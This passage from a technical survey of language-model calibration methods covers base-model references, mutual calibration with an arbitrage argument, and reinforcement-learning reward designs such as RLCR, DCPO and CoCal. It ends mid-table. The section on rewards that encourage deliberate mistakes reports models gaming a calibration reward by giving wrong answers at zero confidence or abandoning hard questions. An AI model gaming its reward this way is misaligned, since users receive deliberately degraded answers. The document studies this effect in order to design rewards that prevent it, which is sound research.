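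Projection transfers well between sets of free-text questions. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one set and tested it on another, its average ECE hardly changed, whereas the ECE of a temperature fitted to labelled answers rose by 8.9 percentage points. Changing the projection's design can help one model and harm another. Replacing the linear layer with a small three-layer network cut Qwen2.5 7B's ECE on TriviaQA from 13.9% to 5.0% but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 3.9% to 15.3%. A developer needs labelled answers to tell which version is better calibrated for a given model.

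### Memory and gains compared

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) separates methods that query the reference model on every input from those that use it only for fitting. BaseCal's projection falls in between because it keeps a small part of the base model.

| Method | Second model needed for fitting | Kept for every query | Extra memory per query, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | Any base model, even a much smaller one | One temperature | None |
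| *SupportCal* | Its own base and several others | One temperature | None |
| DiCal | Its own base, with access to every layer | One temperature | None |
| BaseCal, projection | Its own base | A linear layer and the base's output layer | 1.1 GB |
| BaseCal, re-evaluation | None | The whole base model | 16 GB |

Re-evaluation roughly doubles the memory and arithmetic for each answer because the second model is as large as the first. It less than doubles the time, because a model can score a finished answer in one pass instead of token by token. If the developer post-trained the model with adapters, re-evaluation needs no extra memory.

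The newer methods' gains over DACA on multiple-choice questions are uncertain. Two groups tested DACA on Llama 3.1 8B with MMLU, and both measured an uncorrected ECE of about 11%. With DACA, Tan and colleagues got 4.7%, while the DiCal paper reports 7.8%. That difference is as large as most of the reported gains over DACA. There is little reason to keep a second model in memory for questions with fixed options. BaseCal's advantage is that it handles free text directly.

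### Reasoning models

The approach depends on the base model's probabilities reflecting how likely the post-trained model's answers are to be correct, which becomes doubtful when the post-trained model reasons at length before it answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel tested this in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) with five Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They used the base models' probabilities as confidence, once for the final answer without the reasoning and once for the whole response.

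Both failed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models answered about 91% of the questions correctly, but the calibration error of the answer probabilities was 81% (by a variant of ECE that squares the gaps). The base models must have given most of the right answers very little probability, which is unsurprising because they had to predict each result without seeing the calculation. Including the reasoning halved the error. But in the averages for each model, right answers then had higher confidence than wrong ones in only 34% to 43% of comparisons, below the 50% expected from random numbers. Over a long chain of reasoning, the average token probability probably reflects the wording more than the result.

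Zollo and colleagues did not fit a temperature to these probabilities, so they did not test DACA itself. Their own method needs no base model. The reasoning model answers each of a few hundred unlabelled questions twice, and the developer records whether the two answers agree. The developer then fits a rising step function that maps the model's ordinary confidence, such as its average token probability, to the observed rate of agreement. One pair of answers is too little data to estimate this rate for a single question, but hundreds of pairs together show how often the model repeats answers it gives with a certain confidence. After the fitting, each new question takes only one response.

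The method improved calibration across nine reasoning models and five tasks. Its mathematical guarantee covers only agreement between a model's answers, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will still assign it high confidence. A separately trained base model could in principle detect such a mistake, but only if it can follow the reasoning well enough to judge the answer.

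## Correcting a strong model with a weaker, better calibrated one

Base models are usually less accurate than the post-trained models they help to calibrate. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Yuqing Kong and colleagues (2026) work out exactly when a weaker model can improve a stronger one without labelled answers. The weaker model, which serves as the reference, must be calibrated, and the two models' forecasts must contradict each other. The condition includes no requirement about accuracy.

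### Mutual calibration

Suppose a strong model forecasts whether investments will double in value. It gives half of them (Group A) a 10% chance and the other half (Group B) a 70% chance. The weaker reference model gives every investment a 50% chance and is calibrated, so half of all the investments do double. The strong model's forecasts average only 40%, so it isn't calibrated.

Two models are mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both of them calibrated. Let $Q_1$ be the strong model's forecast, $Q_0$ the reference's and $Y$ the outcome. The developer knows how often each pair of forecasts occurs, but not the outcomes. The models are mutually calibrated if some joint distribution of $Q_0$, $Q_1$ and $Y$ matches those frequencies and satisfies

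$$\Pr(Y=y \mid Q_0=q)=q(y) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(Y=y \mid Q_1=q)=q(y)$$

for every forecast $q$ that the model in question makes and every outcome $y$.

Kong and colleagues prove that if two models are not mutually calibrated, one fixed rule for changing the strong model's forecasts lowers its expected loss under every pattern of outcomes for which the reference is calibrated. If the models are mutually calibrated, no such rule exists. The theorem covers the Brier score, log loss and other smooth, strictly proper scoring rules.

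If some pattern of outcomes makes both models calibrated, the strong model's forecasts might already equal the true frequencies, and then any change would make them worse. Suppose the reference in the example had always forecast 40%. The true rate might be 40% in both groups, which would make the strong model badly wrong. But the rates might also be 10% and 70%, as the strong model forecasts, so any change risks making its forecasts worse.

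The same reasoning applies to multiple-choice questions. Suppose a calibrated reference gives its answers 60% confidence on 100 questions, so 60 of them are right, and the strong model gives its answers 99% confidence. If both models choose the same answer on 90 questions, the strong model can be right on at most 60 of those plus the other 10, or 70 in total, so its 99% confidence must be too high. If they choose the same answer on only 60 questions, the strong model could be right on all 100, and the comparison can't show that it is overconfident.

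### The link to arbitrage

Arbitrage is a set of trades that makes a profit whatever happens. Suppose one investor believes the reference, another believes the strong model, and each accepts any bet that looks profitable by their own probabilities. A trader could offer them the following bets on each investment. The table shows the trader's gain or loss in dollars.

| | Investment doubles | It doesn't |
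|---|---|---|
| Bet with the reference's believer | −51 | +50 |
| Bet with the strong model's believer, Group A | +90 | −11 |
| Bet with the strong model's believer, Group B | +30 | −71 |
| Total for each investment in Group A | +39 | +39 |
| Total for each investment in Group B | −21 | −21 |

Both investors expect a small profit. At 50%, for example, the first expects to gain 50 cents. But the trader makes $39 on every investment in Group A and loses $21 on every one in Group B. The groups are the same size, so the average profit is $9, regardless of how many investments double.

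Economists proved in 1982 that nobody can make a riskless profit this way from people whose beliefs come from the same starting assumptions. Mutual calibration is the equivalent condition for models. Kong and colleagues also show that the largest riskless profit, with stakes limited to one unit, is between one and two times the smallest total calibration error that the two models could have. A large arbitrage opportunity therefore proves that at least one model is badly calibrated, but not which one, so anyone using the method has to assume that the reference is reliable.

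### Projecting the forecasts

The method makes the smallest change to the strong model's forecasts that removes the contradiction. In the example, it replaces 10% with $q_A$ and 70% with $q_B$. The new forecasts have to average 50%, so $q_A + q_B = 1$. With the Brier score as the measure of distance, the problem is

$$\min_{q_A+q_B=1}\; \tfrac12(q_A-0.1)^2+\tfrac12(q_B-0.7)^2.$$

Raising both forecasts by 10 percentage points, to 20% and 80%, raises the average by 10 points while moving the forecasts the smallest distance. That distance is $\tfrac12(0.1)^2+\tfrac12(0.1)^2=0.01$.

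The expected squared error falls by the same amount. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the unknown true rates in the two groups. A forecast of $r$ for an event with true rate $p$ has an expected squared error of $(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so it cancels when we subtract the new error from the old one:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\tfrac12\bigl[(0.1-p_A)^2-(0.2-p_A)^2\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[(0.7-p_B)^2-(0.8-p_B)^2\bigr]\\
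&\quad=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.2\,p_A-0.03)+(0.2\,p_B-0.15)\bigr]\\
&\quad=0.1\,(p_A+p_B)-0.09.
\end{aligned}$$

Because the reference is calibrated, $p_A+p_B=1$ and the reduction is 0.01, whatever the two rates are.

| True rates in A and B | Squared error before | Squared error after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 10 points | 0 |
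| 30% and 70% | 0.23 | 0.22 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 50% and 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 30 points | 30 points |
| 90% and 10% | 0.59 | 0.58 | 70 points | 70 points |

The theorem guarantees a better proper score but not a lower calibration error, which here is the average gap between forecast and true rate. The calibration error falls only when the true rate in Group A is between 10% and 30%. In the second row, the method makes a correct forecast for Group B wrong, but the improvement in Group A outweighs this.

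Distillation from the same reference would have trained the strong model to predict 50% every time, for a squared error of 0.25. With true rates of 20% and 80%, that is much worse than leaving the strong model uncorrected. Projection keeps the strong model's distinction between the groups.

The best correction also depends on the scoring rule. Under log loss, the projected forecasts would be about 18% and 82%.

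A realistic reference makes many different forecasts, and each one adds constraints. For example, among all questions to which the reference assigns a probability of 60%, the event must happen 60% of the time. The constraints are linear, so a standard convex solver can find the forecasts nearest to the strong model's that satisfy them. In general, the expected loss falls by at least the distance moved, and Kong and colleagues prove that no larger reduction can be guaranteed.

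### When the reference is wrong

Real references are never perfectly calibrated. Suppose the reference in the example predicts 50% but the true overall rate is $b$. Then $p_A+p_B=2b$, and the reduction in squared error becomes $0.2b-0.09$.

| True overall rate | Change in squared error |
|---|---|
| 60% | −0.03 |
| 50% | −0.01 |
| 45% | 0 |
| 40% | +0.01 |

The correction helps as long as the reference's average is closer to the true rate than the strong model's is. Here the strong model averages 40% and the reference 50%, so the correction helps if the true rate is above 45%.

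The general theorem for imperfect references is much more cautious:

$$\text{reduction in loss}\;\ge\; A-B\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Here $A$ is the distance moved, $B$ grows with the size of the correction, and $\varepsilon$ is the reference's calibration error. Because of the square root, even a small error can remove the guarantee. In the example, the formula guarantees an improvement only if the reference is within a quarter of a percentage point of the truth, although the real margin is five points. The formula is therefore little help in deciding whether a particular base model is good enough.

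A developer can use labelled questions to check whether a base model is better calibrated than its post-trained version. Kong and colleagues estimated how many would be needed to show reliably that the base model had a lower expected calibration error (ECE). Fewer than 200 were enough in eight of their nine tests, and the ninth needed 750. But a developer with 200 labelled questions could also use them to fit a temperature, which weakens the case for a method without labels.

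### Tests on three model families

The experiments used Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, with each model's own base version as the reference. The post-trained models reasoned before they answered, while the base models answered directly. The procedure was:

1. Run both models on unlabelled questions and record each one's answer letter and confidence, rounded to the nearest percentage point.
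2. Count how often each pair of reports occurs, such as "B, 97%" from the strong model with "B, 62%" from the reference.
3. Find the nearest set of forecasts for the strong model that is compatible with a calibrated reference.
4. Save the result as a lookup table that might, for example, turn "B, 97%" into "B, 85%", and discard the reference.

The distance measure in step 3 came from a proper scoring rule that rewards right answers and penalises the squared error of the stated confidence.

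The tests covered MMLU, MMLU-Redux (a hand-corrected subset of MMLU), and CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. For comparison, Kong and colleagues included DACA (the method of Luo and colleagues) and a temperature fitted to labelled answers. The middle five columns show the ECE in percent.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy, base and post-trained | Base | No correction | Projection | DACA | Labelled temperature | Brier score with projection |
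|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen3 | 74.6%, 79.7% | 2.7 | 14.9 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 0.158 → 0.141 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 | 64.4%, 70.4% | 0.9 | 26.1 | 14.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0.264 → 0.218 |
| MMLU, Ministral 3 | 72.6%, 76.4% | 5.6 | 20.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 0.214 → 0.176 |
| MMLU-Redux, Qwen3 | 77.2%, 82.5% | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 4.3 | 0.136 → 0.124 |
| MMLU-Redux, Llama 3.1 | 65.4%, 70.9% | 2.1 | 25.3 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.255 → 0.212 |
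| MMLU-Redux, Ministral 3 | 75.7%, 80.3% | 5.3 | 16.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 0.173 → 0.148 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3 | 83.2%, 82.8% | 6.1 | 13.6 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 0.145 → 0.131 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 | 71.3%, 78.3% | 3.6 | 21.0 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 0.210 → 0.178 |
| CommonsenseQA, Ministral 3 | 69.9%, 75.4% | 13.5 | 16.9 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 0.205 → 0.178 |

Projection lowered the ECE and the Brier score in all nine tests. It can change answers as well as confidence, but accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The average ECE fell from 18.6% to 7.5% with projection, 8.0% with DACA and 4.8% with the labelled temperature. DACA had a lower Brier score than projection in seven of the nine tests, even though it fits only one number. Projection offers a stronger theoretical guarantee than DACA but no clear practical advantage.

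The reference model's information about individual questions matters. When Kong and colleagues replaced the base model with a dummy that gave every option the same probability, the ECE on MMLU-Redux fell by less than two percentage points for each model. The dummy has no such information, although it is perfectly calibrated if the options are in random order.

The correction clearly failed for Llama 3.1, whose corrected Brier scores were worse than the score from always giving the model's overall accuracy as its confidence (0.209 on MMLU). A plausible reason is that projection stops as soon as the model's predictions no longer contradict the reference, so it leaves any overconfidence that is consistent with the reference.

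A poorly calibrated reference can still help. On CommonsenseQA, the Ministral 3 base model had an ECE of 13.5%, but projection reduced the post-trained model's ECE from 16.9% to 5.7%. The post-trained model was overconfident and the base model was probably underconfident, so their errors partly cancelled when projection moved the post-trained model part of the way towards the base model.

Averaging the two models' confidences on each question is simpler than projection and gave a better (lower) Brier score for all three families on both MMLU and MMLU-Redux. On MMLU, the mean score was 0.154 with averaging and 0.178 with projection. The base model's confidence evidently contains information about individual questions that a lookup table loses. But averaging requires running the second model on every query.

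### How rounding affects the correction

The method's results depend heavily on how finely it rounds confidence. The table shows the ECE on MMLU-Redux for four of the six step sizes tested.

| Rounding step | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8.0% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| 2 points | 5.0% | 16.2% | 4.4% |
| 1 point (default) | 3.5% | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 points | 9.9% | 5.1% | 8.5% |

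With finer steps, fewer questions share the same report from the reference. If every report were unique, the calibration constraint would apply to each question separately, and the method would pull the strong model's confidence much closer to the reference's. That would help a very overconfident model such as Llama 3.1 but could overcorrect the others. Finer steps also leave more new reports without an entry in the lookup table, and the method doesn't change reports that have no entry. Even at the default step, up to 6% of the MMLU-Redux reports had none.

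The theorem assumes that the developer knows exactly how often each pair of reports occurs, so it doesn't help in choosing the step. Kong and colleagues used a step of one point in every test instead of tuning it. A developer would need labelled answers to find out which step suits a particular model.

The measured ECE also depends on the number of bins. Qwen3's corrected ECE is 3.5% with 10 bins and 6.4% with 15, which is still about half its uncorrected error.

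### Cost and open-ended answers

The second model runs only while the developer builds the lookup table. Kong and colleagues ran all six models in about six hours on one chip, and the solver took at most 5.5 seconds for each test at the default step. As with DACA, even a 70-billion-parameter reference would need only a minute or two to process the 1,531 unlabelled questions used for MMLU. Generating the strong model's reasoning would take longer, but a developer would also have to do that to fit a temperature.

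The optimisation is small because each model reports only its top answer and its confidence in that answer. With four options, that confidence is between 25% and 100%, so rounding to whole percentages allows 304 different reports. The optimisation has one unknown for each combination of an observed pair of reports and a possible right answer, which is at most 6,124 unknowns for 1,531 questions. If the models instead reported rounded probabilities for all four options, there would be 176,851 possible reports, and few would occur twice.

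Open-ended answers make this much worse. Ten thousand questions with ten thousand different right answers could require a hundred million unknowns. Even if a solver could handle them, a correction for "Paris, 83%" wouldn't help with a question about chemistry. References are still available, since Tan and colleagues found that base models are also better calibrated than post-trained ones on free-text questions. A possible workaround is to ask both models whether the strong model's answer is correct, which leaves only two outcomes. The reference would then have to be calibrated when judging a stronger model's answers, and Kong and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions.

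### Larger models and smaller references

The largest models tested with projection had 14 billion parameters. In an earlier version of the paper, Kong and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen3. They built each lookup table from the test questions, without the answers, so the figures for the 8B model differ from those above.

| Model | ECE on MMLU-Redux | ECE on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 37.4% → 34.9% | 37.7% → 21.8% |
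| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.6% → 21.0% | 25.7% → 8.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.1% → 9.7% | 16.6% → 3.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.5% → 6.6% | 13.9% → 3.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 10.7% → 6.1% | 14.8% → 2.3% |

On MMLU-Redux, projection removed only 7% of the smallest model's error, but at least 40% for models with 4 billion parameters or more. This is encouraging, but in every test the reference was the strong model's own base version, which had just as many parameters, though it was usually less accurate. The experiments therefore don't show whether a small reference can correct a large model.

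In theory, a weaker reference model can still guarantee an improvement in a strong model's calibration, but large calibration errors are harder to detect with it. Suppose a calibrated reference has 95% confidence in its answers and the strong model agrees with it on 95% of questions. The strong model's accuracy must then be between 90% and 100%. If both figures are 60%, its accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. A confidence of 99% is possible for a calibrated strong model in either case, but in the first case it can exceed the model's accuracy by at most 9 percentage points.

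Other evidence on small references is indirect. DACA calibrated GPT-4o with small base models, but it fits a single temperature and drops the disagreements that projection relies on. *SupportCal* covers post-trained models of up to 32 billion parameters, but takes its additional references from the same size group as the model it corrects. In a related task, choosing which test questions to label, *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model worked well as a stand-in for one ten times larger. The labels in that task can correct the stand-in's mistakes, but projection has no labels to show when its reference is wrong.

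## Learning confidence during reinforcement learning, with and without a separate predictor

In reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, a program marks every response as right or wrong. Training therefore produces hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of what the model can and can't do, information that reference models lack. A developer can use these examples to teach the model to state its own confidence, or to train a small separate network to predict it.

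### Why a reward of 1 or 0 encourages confident guessing

In the usual setup, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model also gives a confidence, the reward doesn't depend on it. A lucky guess at 100% confidence earns as much as a careful right answer at 60%, and a wrong answer earns 0 at any confidence.

This reward also distorts confidence measured by repeated sampling. Suppose that, on many similar questions, a model's top answer is right 60% of the time and its second answer 40%. If the model gives the two answers in those proportions, it is calibrated, and its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always giving the top answer raises the average to 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model towards repeating that answer, and repeated sampling would then show 100% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time.

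In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The model's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but almost all its stated confidences were between 90% and 100%. On six other datasets, its accuracy hardly changed and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 40% to 46%.

### How GRPO replaced the value model with an average

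A reward of 1 means more on a hard question than on an easy one. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore calculate an advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward. Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a value model to predict the expected reward. The value model is often as large as the policy, the model the developer wants to improve. Training a value model of equal size for a 70-billion-parameter policy takes another 1.12 TB of memory. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the probability of a right answer, so the value model is in effect a full-size confidence predictor.

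Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no value model. The policy writes several responses to each question, and their average reward serves as the expected reward. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If five of eight responses are right, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each right response has an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29.

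An average of a few numbers thus replaces a model as large as the policy. Generating a group of responses to each question takes extra compute, but the policy learns from all of them.

The average is available only during training because calculating it requires the right answers. It also doesn't stop the policy from becoming overconfident. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* that GRPO often leaves wrong responses with higher token probabilities than right ones, which they attribute to an advantage formula that ignores the model's uncertainty. To get a confidence for new questions, the developer must train something to produce it. CaOPD, for example, distills the group's success rate into the model.

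### RLCR: a penalty for misstated confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. As for any forecast, the expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

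$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. The expected reward is then $p^2$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
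| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | **0.36** |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The maximum is $0.6^2 = 0.36$, which matches the formula. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If it gave its second choice and honestly reported 40% confidence, it would earn only 0.16.

RLCR gives a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions, though. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under the 1-or-0 scheme, but only 0.03 under RLCR. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 under RLCR.

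### RLCR compared with a second full-size model

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with two separate predictors, both trained on responses from the model that had learned from the 1-or-0 reward. One was a classifier made from another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which means running a second full-size model for every query. The other was a linear probe, a single layer applied to the model's final hidden state.

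| Training on HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| 1-or-0 reward | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| 1-or-0 reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 10% | 53.9% | 38% |
| 1-or-0 reward, 7B classifier | 63.0% | 7% | 53.9% | 24% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

Without a second model, RLCR had a lower ECE than the full-size classifier on HotpotQA and elsewhere. On mathematics, both had an ECE of 10%, compared with 26% for the 1-or-0 reward alone. But the classifier gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones in 78% of comparisons, compared with 67% for RLCR.

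RLCR makes responses longer because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence. On HotpotQA, it raised the average response length from 92 tokens to 249. Without the analysis, responses averaged 113 tokens, but the ECE was 9% instead of 3%. Asking the ordinary model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 37% to 34%, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

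The analysis can also help a smaller second model. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to judge responses with and without the analysis. The two smaller classifiers were better calibrated with it, while the largest did about equally well either way.

The method worked less well on some other models. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA only from 36% to 23%. The Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.24 from always stating the model's overall accuracy as its confidence. With OLMo 2 7B, the ECE fell from 38% to 9%, but the Brier score of 0.24 only matched the score from that constant forecast.

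### Rewards that encourage deliberate mistakes

A model can be perfectly calibrated by always giving wrong answers and stating 0% confidence in them. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model did this, and its accuracy fell to zero. RLCR avoids the problem because its reward for correctness is large enough that the model earns more by trying to answer correctly.

The balance is delicate. If the squared error has a weight of $k$, an honest model's expected reward is

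$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

With $k = 2$, this equals $p(2p - 1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. On such questions, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. Replacing the squared error with log loss creates the same incentive when $p$ is below about 65%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, published a general test for such rewards in July. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Honesty pays if $f$ rises with confidence, $g$ falls, and

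$$c\,f'(c) + (1-c)\,g'(c) = 0.$$

So moving the stated confidence slightly away from the true probability of being right does not raise the average reward. To rule out deliberate mistakes as well, the reward for a right answer must be at least as high as the reward for a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. RLCR meets both conditions.

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on several rewards. The table shows its accuracy on the hard questions in DeepMath-103K, a mathematics dataset, and on easy and hard questions from a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

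| Reward | Deliberate mistakes pay when the chance of success is | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | Never | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR (weight 1) | Never | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Squared error with weight 2 | Below 50% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Log loss with weight 1 | Below 65% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | Never | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

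Doubling the weight of the squared error destroyed the model's accuracy on DeepMath. On HotpotQA, it halved accuracy on hard questions but reduced it by only about a sixth on easy ones. This pattern would be expected if the model gave up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong. The same flawed reward did little harm on another mathematics dataset, where it reduced accuracy by less than half a point.

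A reward that gives no incentive for deliberate mistakes can still make a model worse. The Brier-log hybrid, which penalizes overconfidence especially severely, is one such reward, and the model trained with it lost almost 13 points on DeepMath. The theory describes the best possible policy under a reward, which a real training run may not reach.

### DCPO: one reward for the answer, another for the confidence

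RLCR applies one combined reward to every token in a response, so a badly stated confidence can penalize good reasoning. A right answer with a stated confidence of 10% earns 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If the group's average reward is 0.5, this response has a negative advantage, and training makes its correct reasoning less likely.

Zhengzhao Ma and colleagues designed DCPO in March 2026 to prevent this. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, describe how it works:

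1. The policy writes a group of responses, each with reasoning, an answer and a confidence.
2. Each response gets a reward of 1 or 0 for its answer. The resulting advantage applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens.
3. Each confidence gets a separate reward, and the resulting advantage applies only to the confidence tokens.

The confidence reward is $-|c - t|$, where $c$ is the confidence and $t$ is the target. The target is halfway between the response's mark, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the group's success rate. If five of eight responses are right, the target is 81% for right responses and 31% for wrong ones.

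This target reduces noise, but Tan and colleagues point out that the reward is not a proper scoring rule. DCPO can reward the model for exaggerating its confidence in both directions. Suppose five of the model's eight responses are right, but it can't tell which. Because the penalty is the absolute difference between the report and the target, the best single report is the median target, 81%, although the accuracy is 62.5%. If three of the eight were right, the best report would be 19%, although the accuracy would be 37.5%.

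The separation is also incomplete because the two advantages apply to different tokens but change the same weights. Learning to state confidence can therefore still affect reasoning.

### CoCal: a small network trained on the policy's hidden states

Ni and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong tool for learning confidence. It suits reasoning, because nobody can specify the best sequence of tokens in advance. Once a program has marked a response, though, the mark is an ordinary label, and a network can learn to predict it directly. Their method, Companion Confidence Calibration (CoCal), dates from September 2026 and works as follows:

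1. Train the policy with ordinary GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0.
2. For each response, save the final layer's hidden state at the last token, the average hidden state over the whole response, and the mark.
3. Train a four-layer network to predict the mark from these saved states, in the order in which the policy produced the responses.
4. For each new answer, run the small network on the hidden states that the policy has already computed.

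Training minimizes the network's squared error, a proper scoring rule, so its best prediction is the probability that the response is right. A variant called group supervision changes the target for right responses from 1 to the group's success rate, $p$, and keeps the target for wrong responses at 0. If the network can't distinguish right from wrong responses to a question, the average target is $p \times p = p^2$, so this variant tends to make the network underconfident.

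For Qwen3-8B, the layer sizes imply a network of about 19.5 million weights, or 0.24% as many as the policy has. The first layer grows with the width of the policy's hidden state, not with the policy's total size. For a 70-billion-parameter policy with a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, a network of the same design would be about 0.05% as large as the policy.

The table compares what the different approaches add for a policy with 8 billion parameters.

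| Approach | Extra memory for training | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value model of equal size | 128 GB | None |
| Classifier of equal size | 128 GB | A second model (16 GB) reads the response |
| RLCR | None | The policy writes an analysis and a confidence |
| DCPO | None | The policy writes a confidence |
| CoCal | 0.3 GB | A small network (0.04 GB) reads the hidden states |

Training the small network took about 15 seconds. Running it took 0.2 milliseconds per response, compared with 372 milliseconds for the policy to generate one. The saved states for all 245,760 training responses would take up about 4 GB at 16 bits per number.

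### What CoCal achieved

Ni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 math problems and tested it on MATH-500, which has 500 problems of mixed difficulty, and on four sets from the American competitions AMC and AIME. The table gives averages over the five sets. The last column shows how often a right response had higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Right above wrong |
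|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 53.9% | 10.5% | 86% |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 13.9% | 83% |
| GRPO, agreement among ten responses | 63.8% | 12.9% | 90% |
| GRPO, same small network trained afterwards | 63.8% | 12.0% | 87% |
| GRPO with CoCal | 63.8% | 9.6% | 90% |

CoCal distinguished right from wrong responses as well as sampling ten responses did, using a tiny fraction of the compute. Its ECE advantage over RLCR is too small to mean much, because the competition sets have only 30 to 45 questions each and RLCR's ECE had been 9.7% earlier in the same training run. The gap was similar on Qwen3-14B, where ECE was 8.2% for CoCal and 9.0% for RLCR.

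CoCal's lead was much larger on factual questions, which none of the methods had trained on. With group supervision, its average ECE over five datasets was 10.4%, compared with 35.4% for RLCR and 48.3% for DCPO. The downward bias of the group target probably helped, because the policy's accuracy was only 31%. The bias can't be the whole explanation, since the version with 1-or-0 targets also had a far lower ECE than RLCR on questions from SQuAD, a reading dataset (7.4% versus 28.4%).

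This contradicts Damani and colleagues' result, in which a linear probe transferred to new subjects much worse than RLCR did. CoCal's network has more layers than a linear probe and reads the average over the whole response. It also learned from every stage of training, including early stages when the policy made more mistakes. Those early mistakes seem to matter, because the same network had an ECE of 17.6% on the factual questions when it learned only from the finished policy's responses. But that was still about half of RLCR's error, so the network's design or the choice of tasks must matter too.

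Reusing old responses also saves compute. Generating the same number of new ones from the finished policy took 14 hours on one chip, almost as long as the 17 hours of reinforcement learning. A developer could probably use far fewer, since the responses from the first ten of 120 training steps were enough for an ECE of 9.0% on the policy at step 40. Generating that many would take a little over an hour.

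### Does rewarding calibration reduce accuracy?

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR keeps the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning, but Ni and colleagues found that RLCR was 9.9 percentage points less accurate and DCPO 5.0 points less accurate. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also ran RLCR in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1.

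| Researchers and test | Policy | Accuracy with 1-or-0 reward | Accuracy with RLCR | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.9 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.9 |
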